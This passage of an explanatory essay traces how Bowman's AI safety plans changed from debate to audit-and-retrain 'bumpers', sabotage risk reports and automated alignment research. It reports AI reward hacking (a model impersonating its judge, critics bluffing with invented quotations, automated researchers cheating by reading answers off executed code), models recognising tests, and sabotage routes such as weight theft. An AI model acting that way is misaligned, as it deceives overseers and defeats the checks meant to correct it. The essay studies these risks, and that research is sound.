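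This format is close to one proposed at the 2023 talk by a listener, who asked why debate should make anyone argue for a position they don't hold, when scientists get by with peer review. Bowman answered that peer review works because we can assume people believe what they submit, and we shouldn't assume that of a model. He thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, was a better comparison. But he expected to give debaters more choice over their claims once the questions became open-ended. Elasky and colleagues went further and let both models say what they thought. Their advisers therefore never had to lie, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy but less informative about models that try to deceive.

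### Blind spots and shared errors

Bowman responded to the worry that debaters will learn to exploit judges by arguing that a careful judge learns from being fooled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a judge that couldn't learn. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed model as the reward. By 30% of the way through training without an opponent, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

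Adding a critic, played by the same model, raised the judge's peak accuracy modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. It also kept the judge reliable for much longer, with accuracy staying near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters more than the gain on real tasks, where nobody has an answer key to check when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them. An opponent protects the judge from a debater's tricks, but it also learns tricks of its own. A human judge who gets feedback might learn to spot these tricks, as Bowman hoped, but this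 experiment gives no evidence either way.

People also bring mistaken beliefs to a debate. Experiments using science fiction stories can't test the effect of those beliefs, because nobody has an opinion about the stories beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known topics in science and technology, and made sure that about half of their participants began with a false belief. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser didn't improve accuracy. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't far from guessing. Confidence was only a partial guide to accuracy, since judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. The participants had no training as judges, so the study doesn't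 show whether practice removes blind spots.

Model judges did worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most other models showed no clear gain. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Large-scale training would need a proxy for human judges. In his 2023 slides, Bowman said model judges were likely a good one, but these results make that harder to assume.

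Using several judges may help. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggested diverse juries as a remedy. In the experiment, groups of people whose votes were weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Larger panels of model judges brought no significant improvement.

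Another listener in 2023 asked what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong, so that one gives a plausible argument and the other has no reply. Bowman said the judge must then verify the evidence and logic directly, without taking the other debater's silence as agreement. He said a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof", and checking it could take a very long time. This is a good answer if judges do check. But in the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit, the model judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's opinion as testimony, and a person short of time might do the same.

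### Answers with no short argument

Bowman's version of debate is not meant for questions whose simplest correct argument is too complicated for a judge to follow. Bowman said that if such questions turned out to be central to safety, researchers would have to return to something like the original proposal, which still had unsolved theoretical problems.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras advanced some of that theory by designing protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, while a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem, so in 2025 the same researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate*. Elasky and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. None of the experiments above uses it. Michael and colleagues saw little obfuscation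 in their debates, but those debates were about short stories, where obfuscation is unlikely because a quotation can settle most disputes.

### From checkable subjects to harder ones

Bowman noted that the whole plan depends on one large assumption. Judges will train on subjects where somebody can check the answers, and their accuracy must carry over to debates on subjects that are "significantly harder and more alien". Whether it will was an open question in 2023 and still is.

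Results from debates on QuALITY may not carry over to other fields. A judge trained on QuALITY learns to trust verified quotations and to punish a debater caught misquoting. In mathematics or physics, the evidence might be a simulation or an experiment, and judging it takes different skills. Michael and colleagues also mention that experts may rely on intuition built up from many examples, which a debater might be unable to justify in a few checkable claims.

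In 2023, Radhakrishnan proposed a direct test in which researchers train debaters and a judge together on many tasks, freeze the judge, and then train the debaters on a new task whose answers the researchers know but the judge has never seen. If the plan works, the judge's verdicts should become reliable as the arguments improve. Later experiments have come close to this test but have not run it. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge but stayed within mathematics, and they call transfer to subjects without checkable answers the most critical open question. Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic as the debate they had read. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing, but this tested whether correcting one belief also corrects related beliefs rather than whether skill at judging transfers.

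Even a successful version of Radhakrishnan's test would cover only subjects where people can already check the answers. On other subjects, a judge who started making confident mistakes would get no feedback about them.

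## How Bowman's assessment changed, 2022 to 2026

In 2023 Bowman's main proposal was to get true answers out of a model by having a person judge debates. By 2025 it was to train models with existing methods, test them for misalignment, and retrain the ones that fail.

### Optimism about debate

After the second debate experiment failed in October 2022, Bowman's group said it was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not about using it for reading-comprehension questions with so little time and discussion. It planned to try other settings quickly and drop those that didn't work. A month later, the paper on the sandwiching experiment called its results an "encouraging sign" that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models, which was a claim about whether the research was feasible rather than how well the method worked.

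Bowman went further in December 2023, when he presented the debates between people and the first trials with Claude 2 and then told alignment researchers that "it seems like this protocol basically works". He added that plenty of routine work remained and that he saw no easy way to make the judges really robust.

Even then, Bowman saw a limited role for debate. Trained judges would use it as a last resort, or to check whether other ways of getting truthful answers worked. He didn't expect ordinary users to run debates with their chatbots. For less important questions, a model imitating the judge could take the person's place. Bowman already saw debate partly as a way to test other methods, so his later emphasis on testing was a smaller change than it may appear.

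### From answering questions to supervising agents

In September 2024 Bowman published *The Checklist*, a personal list of what Anthropic or a similar company would have to achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. It centers on the arrival of AI that could replace a person in any job done remotely, including AI research. Before that point, developers must learn to train systems at or somewhat above the level of human experts to do useful work without misbehaving. Bowman called scalable oversight "the central pillar" of this task, especially oversight for training "trustworthy agents for complex open-ended tasks".

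An agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and acting on the result. This makes supervision harder in a way that the question-answering experiments didn't test. A debate judge could spend hours on one question with two possible answers, but someone supervising an agent on a research project may have thousands of actions to check and no answer key, and may have to choose which actions to read even if they could understand them all. Bowman listed the main difficulties as reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), the limits of human attention and, to a lesser extent for now, scheming by the model.

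He also set a lower standard than in 2023, when a judge was supposed to accept an answer only after fully understanding why it was correct. For early human-level systems, Bowman was willing to tolerate some risk of misalignment. He reasoned that nobody would trust these systems with the highest-stakes decisions, and that developers would probably catch bad behavior before it became a global catastrophe. He also thought that safeguards outside the model, such as automated monitoring, might be as important as alignment work at this stage. Progress on safeguards is easier to measure, because researchers can build a model that tries to cause harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. Scalable oversight was therefore the central part of alignment training, but not of the whole safety plan.

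The standard is higher still for systems far beyond human ability. Before they arrive, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved either alignment or a nearly as difficult problem such as corrigibility (ensuring that a system accepts correction). Bowman expected human-level automated researchers to do much of this work, while people kept enough understanding to judge whether it had succeeded.

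Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected in a comment that Bowman listed no concrete research bets for this stage that anyone was already scoping and testing. Greenblatt thought few plausible bets existed and all would probably fail. He gave interpretability, one of Anthropic's main hopes, less than a 10% chance of cutting the risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. He proposed stopping at systems about as capable as top human experts, making them trustworthy enough to defer to, and putting off anything much smarter for at least several years. Another commenter raised the objection, without fully endorsing it, that less careful developers would go ahead anyway, so the careful ones might feel they had to get there first. Greenblatt answered that the US government and its allies should forbid everyone from building such systems.

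That answer depends on governments agreeing, which is also a large assumption. But the objection to Bowman's plan is good, because the essay describes the work for early human-level systems in some detail, while for the harder stage it mostly describes who will do the research.

### Putting up bumpers

Bowman's April 2025 essay, *Putting up Bumpers*, gives a more concrete procedure for the human-level stage. The title refers to the rails that cover the gutters of a bowling lane, so that a beginner's badly aimed ball still hits some pins. Developers would assume that their training might go wrong and put most of their effort into noticing when it has:

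1. Start with a model that has learned from a large body of text but has no training yet as an assistant.
2. Train it to be helpful, harmless and honest by present methods. These include human ratings, ratings from a model that follows written principles, rewards for successful results, and "present-day forms of scalable oversight".
3. At several points in training, run an *alignment audit*, which looks for unintended goals or behavior by many methods at once. Some methods examine the inside of the model and others try to provoke it into misbehaving.
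4. If a warning sign appears, find its approximate cause, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier versions of the model.
5. Go back as far as necessary, change the training and try again.
6. Repeat until the warning signs are gone. If training keeps failing in the same way, change the plan and explain why alignment looks so hard.
7. Release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If there are new warning signs, return to step 4.

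Anthropic had already done a little of this. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan assumes that some known technique would reveal any misalignment serious enough to cause unrecoverable harm in time to prevent it. Bowman also assumes that current training methods can produce an aligned model but won't always do so, and that researchers won't soon have a theory that can predict which attempts will succeed. He supported the claim that detection is feasible by noting that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because misalignment that got past every test might also have gone unnoticed after release.

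Bowman admitted that repeated testing selects for models that pass the tests, which may not be the same as aligned models. A simplified calculation, not from the essay, shows when this matters. Suppose each training attempt produces an aligned model with probability *a*, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned model gets past all the tests with probability *e*. If developers retrain until a model passes, the probability that the passing model is misaligned is:

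(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

Suppose a misaligned model has a 1% chance of passing the tests (*e* = 1%). If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, it takes about two attempts to get a pass, and the passing model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produce an aligned model, it takes about 17 attempts, and the chance rises to 16%. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual success, even if the tests remain equally reliable. The tests may also become less reliable, because a change in training can remove the visible signs of misalignment without removing the cause, which raises *e*.

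Bowman thought developers with excellent versions of all the tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three of the tests might fail after a handful of rounds. He suggested that a separate "red team" of researchers who know every test should try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. The tests need improving if the red team succeeds, but its failure is only indirect evidence of safety, since it can try only a few of the possible misaligned models.

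### Where scalable oversight went

In the bumpers plan, scalable oversight is one of several training methods in step 2. Bowman also describes a limit of the plan: once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, he expects the problems behind scalable oversight research to "start to bite". Existing training methods may then stop producing aligned models, so the loop might never end. A system that is superhuman at reasoning about AI safety might also evade the audits in ways no human tester had thought of. Bowman hopes that developers will by then have automated alignment researchers to help.

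He explained this ordering by saying that models able to automate much of AI research could plausibly be only a couple of years away, and that developers couldn't count on having time to wait for a thorough understanding of alignment. If so, it makes sense to put methods that work on current models first, whatever one thinks of debate. The mixed results from the debate experiments may also have influenced him, but neither essay gives them as a reason or announces an end to work on debate. Anthropic also continued to work on scalable oversight. *Alignment is not solved* (Jan Leike, 2026) reports that the company's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on it.

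Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, gave another reason why the problem seemed less pressing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which thanks Bowman among others for comments, he wrote that developers had not really faced the scalable oversight problem yet. People could still find out what a model was doing by reading the record of its actions, and needed help mainly because there was so much to read. On this view, success in aligning the models of 2025 is little evidence that the same methods will work when nobody can follow the record.

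### What the Opus 4 risk report taught Bowman

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after an alignment audit. Bowman wrote at the time that the audit's methods were "not nearly as strong or as precise" as the company would need within a couple of years. He then led an attempt to estimate the remaining risk. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

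Bowman had expected to make the case with three largely independent arguments, so that if one failed the others would still hold. One would show that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, another that it had no intention of attempting any, and another that monitoring would catch it if it tried. As Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained that November, none of them was strong enough alone:

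- **Capability:** without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things".
- **Alignment:** Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions. But he couldn't rule out that something in a particular conversation would occasionally throw a model off its normal character and give it a chance to do damage.
- **Monitoring:** researchers know what a convincing system would involve, but no leading company had all of it in place. Privacy, infrastructure and response times still forced awkward compromises.

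The report instead sets out nine representative routes to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with the results of safety research, stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sabotaging decisions in government. It defends a few dozen smaller claims and combines the relevant ones into an argument about each route. This method can combine different kinds of partial evidence, but it only works if the nine routes represent the other possible routes. Bowman's team revised the list repeatedly before they were reasonably confident that it did.

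Much of the work was finding out how Anthropic operates, including who would see the model do something odd, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would be alerted at once. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The team found that the argument on two or three of the routes depended on a detail of file permissions that nobody had been tracking. Earlier exercises with hypothetical future models had not exposed practical problems like this. An internal team and METR, an independent evaluator, each disagreed with some details but accepted the overall conclusion.

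The exercise took about six months, so the report came out long after the model. Bowman wanted later reports to take less time, and said that Anthropic had committed to producing them for all models that advance the frontier. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published a risk report, in which it described the model as apparently its best-aligned so far, but also as much more capable and better at getting around restrictions. The risk report gives the company's position, which is not necessarily Bowman's.

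### Can automated researchers do the hard part?

In both essays, Bowman leaves superhuman alignment largely to automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out the research with limited human direction. This only helps if people can tell whether the research is any good.

Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more optimistic in early 2026 than he had ever been. Automated audits showed large improvements between the Claude models of May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to training had nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehavior. But Leike also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks with no clear way to grade the result, and said that nobody really knew why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have reliable grades don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so the techniques have little to improve.

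Leike acknowledged that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. He thought researchers could get around this by automating the parts with measurable results, letting models try many ideas even with poor judgment, and having them replicate the interesting findings. A reader replied that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct each other as independent research groups do. Replication would still catch lucky results, but it is much less useful against errors that every copy shares. The 2022 sandwiching experiment offers a small example of this danger, since groups of people who had all used the same assistant were sometimes nearly certain of a wrong answer.

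Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) put the idea to the test on a problem with a clear score. A weak model trains a stronger one, which resembles Bowman's 2022 proposal to use a weaker model in place of a human supervisor. The score is the share of the performance gap that this training recovers:

(strong model after weak training − weak model) / (strong model after training on correct answers − weak model)

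Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and submitting ideas to a server that scored them. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The result is impressive on the task the copies were working on, but it carried over unevenly to other tasks. Their best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the approach may still work at that scale, but the result suggests that the copies had partly found what suited two small models and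 one dataset. Bowman's worry about repeated audits applies here too, because anyone who keeps adjusting a method against the same score may end up with something that fits only that score.

Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to make predictions about and read off the answers. The researchers still understood the work well enough to catch these entries, and they disqualified them. They expect that checking experiments, more than coming up with ideas, could become the bottleneck.

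Anthropic also suggested that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible when a server scores every attempt, and the researchers chose this problem because it has such a score. Most alignment problems don't, so somebody still has to judge which results matter. The researchers hope that better ways of training strong models with weak ones could eventually teach automated researchers to assess work on such problems, though the uneven results outside the original task make that uncertain.

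Hubinger supported automating alignment research but gave several reasons not to leave the hardest problems to an automated researcher. Aligning that researcher may require solving some of them first, and people who haven't worked on these problems will struggle to give it useful feedback. Hubinger also warned that developers in a race might not have time to wait for the automated researcher's results.

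### When the model suspects a test

The audits in the bumpers plan have to reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are real. Bowman argued that a misaligned model would find it very hard to evade half a dozen different methods at once. If six tests each missed one misaligned model in five, and their errors were independent, all six would miss only about one in 16,000. But a model that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well in every behavioral test, so the errors of those tests would not be independent.

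Hubinger saw signs in 2025 that models were getting better at recognizing when they were being tested. Leike reported that his colleagues had removed a dataset that encouraged Claude Opus 4.5 to suspect it was being tested, and that the model ended up less suspicious and less misaligned. A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, and they estimated how much the suspicion mattered using methods that examine the model's internals. Leike's best guess, which he limited to Anthropic's models, was that the effect was small compared with the overall improvement in alignment. Hubinger expected such methods to hold up better than behavioral tests, because a more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test but not clearly better at keeping signs of the pretense out of its internals.

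It would also help to know how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it nearly always does, it can't use its suspicion to tell a test from a real opportunity, and its good behavior in tests should mostly carry over to ordinary use. If it suspects a test only when there is one, the audits mainly show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the leading AI companies, objects to the loop of testing and retraining. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude Mythos*, Soares accused Anthropic of "superficially retraining until the warning sign disappears" and then calling the model aligned. In his plan, Bowman tells developers to look for the cause and not just the symptom, but he asks only for an approximate cause, and Soares argues that nobody understands the models well enough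 to know whether they have found the cause. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he didn't consider present alignment meaningless, though he agreed that current safety assurance wouldn't be enough for superintelligence. Anthropic warned in its assessment of Mythos Preview that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.
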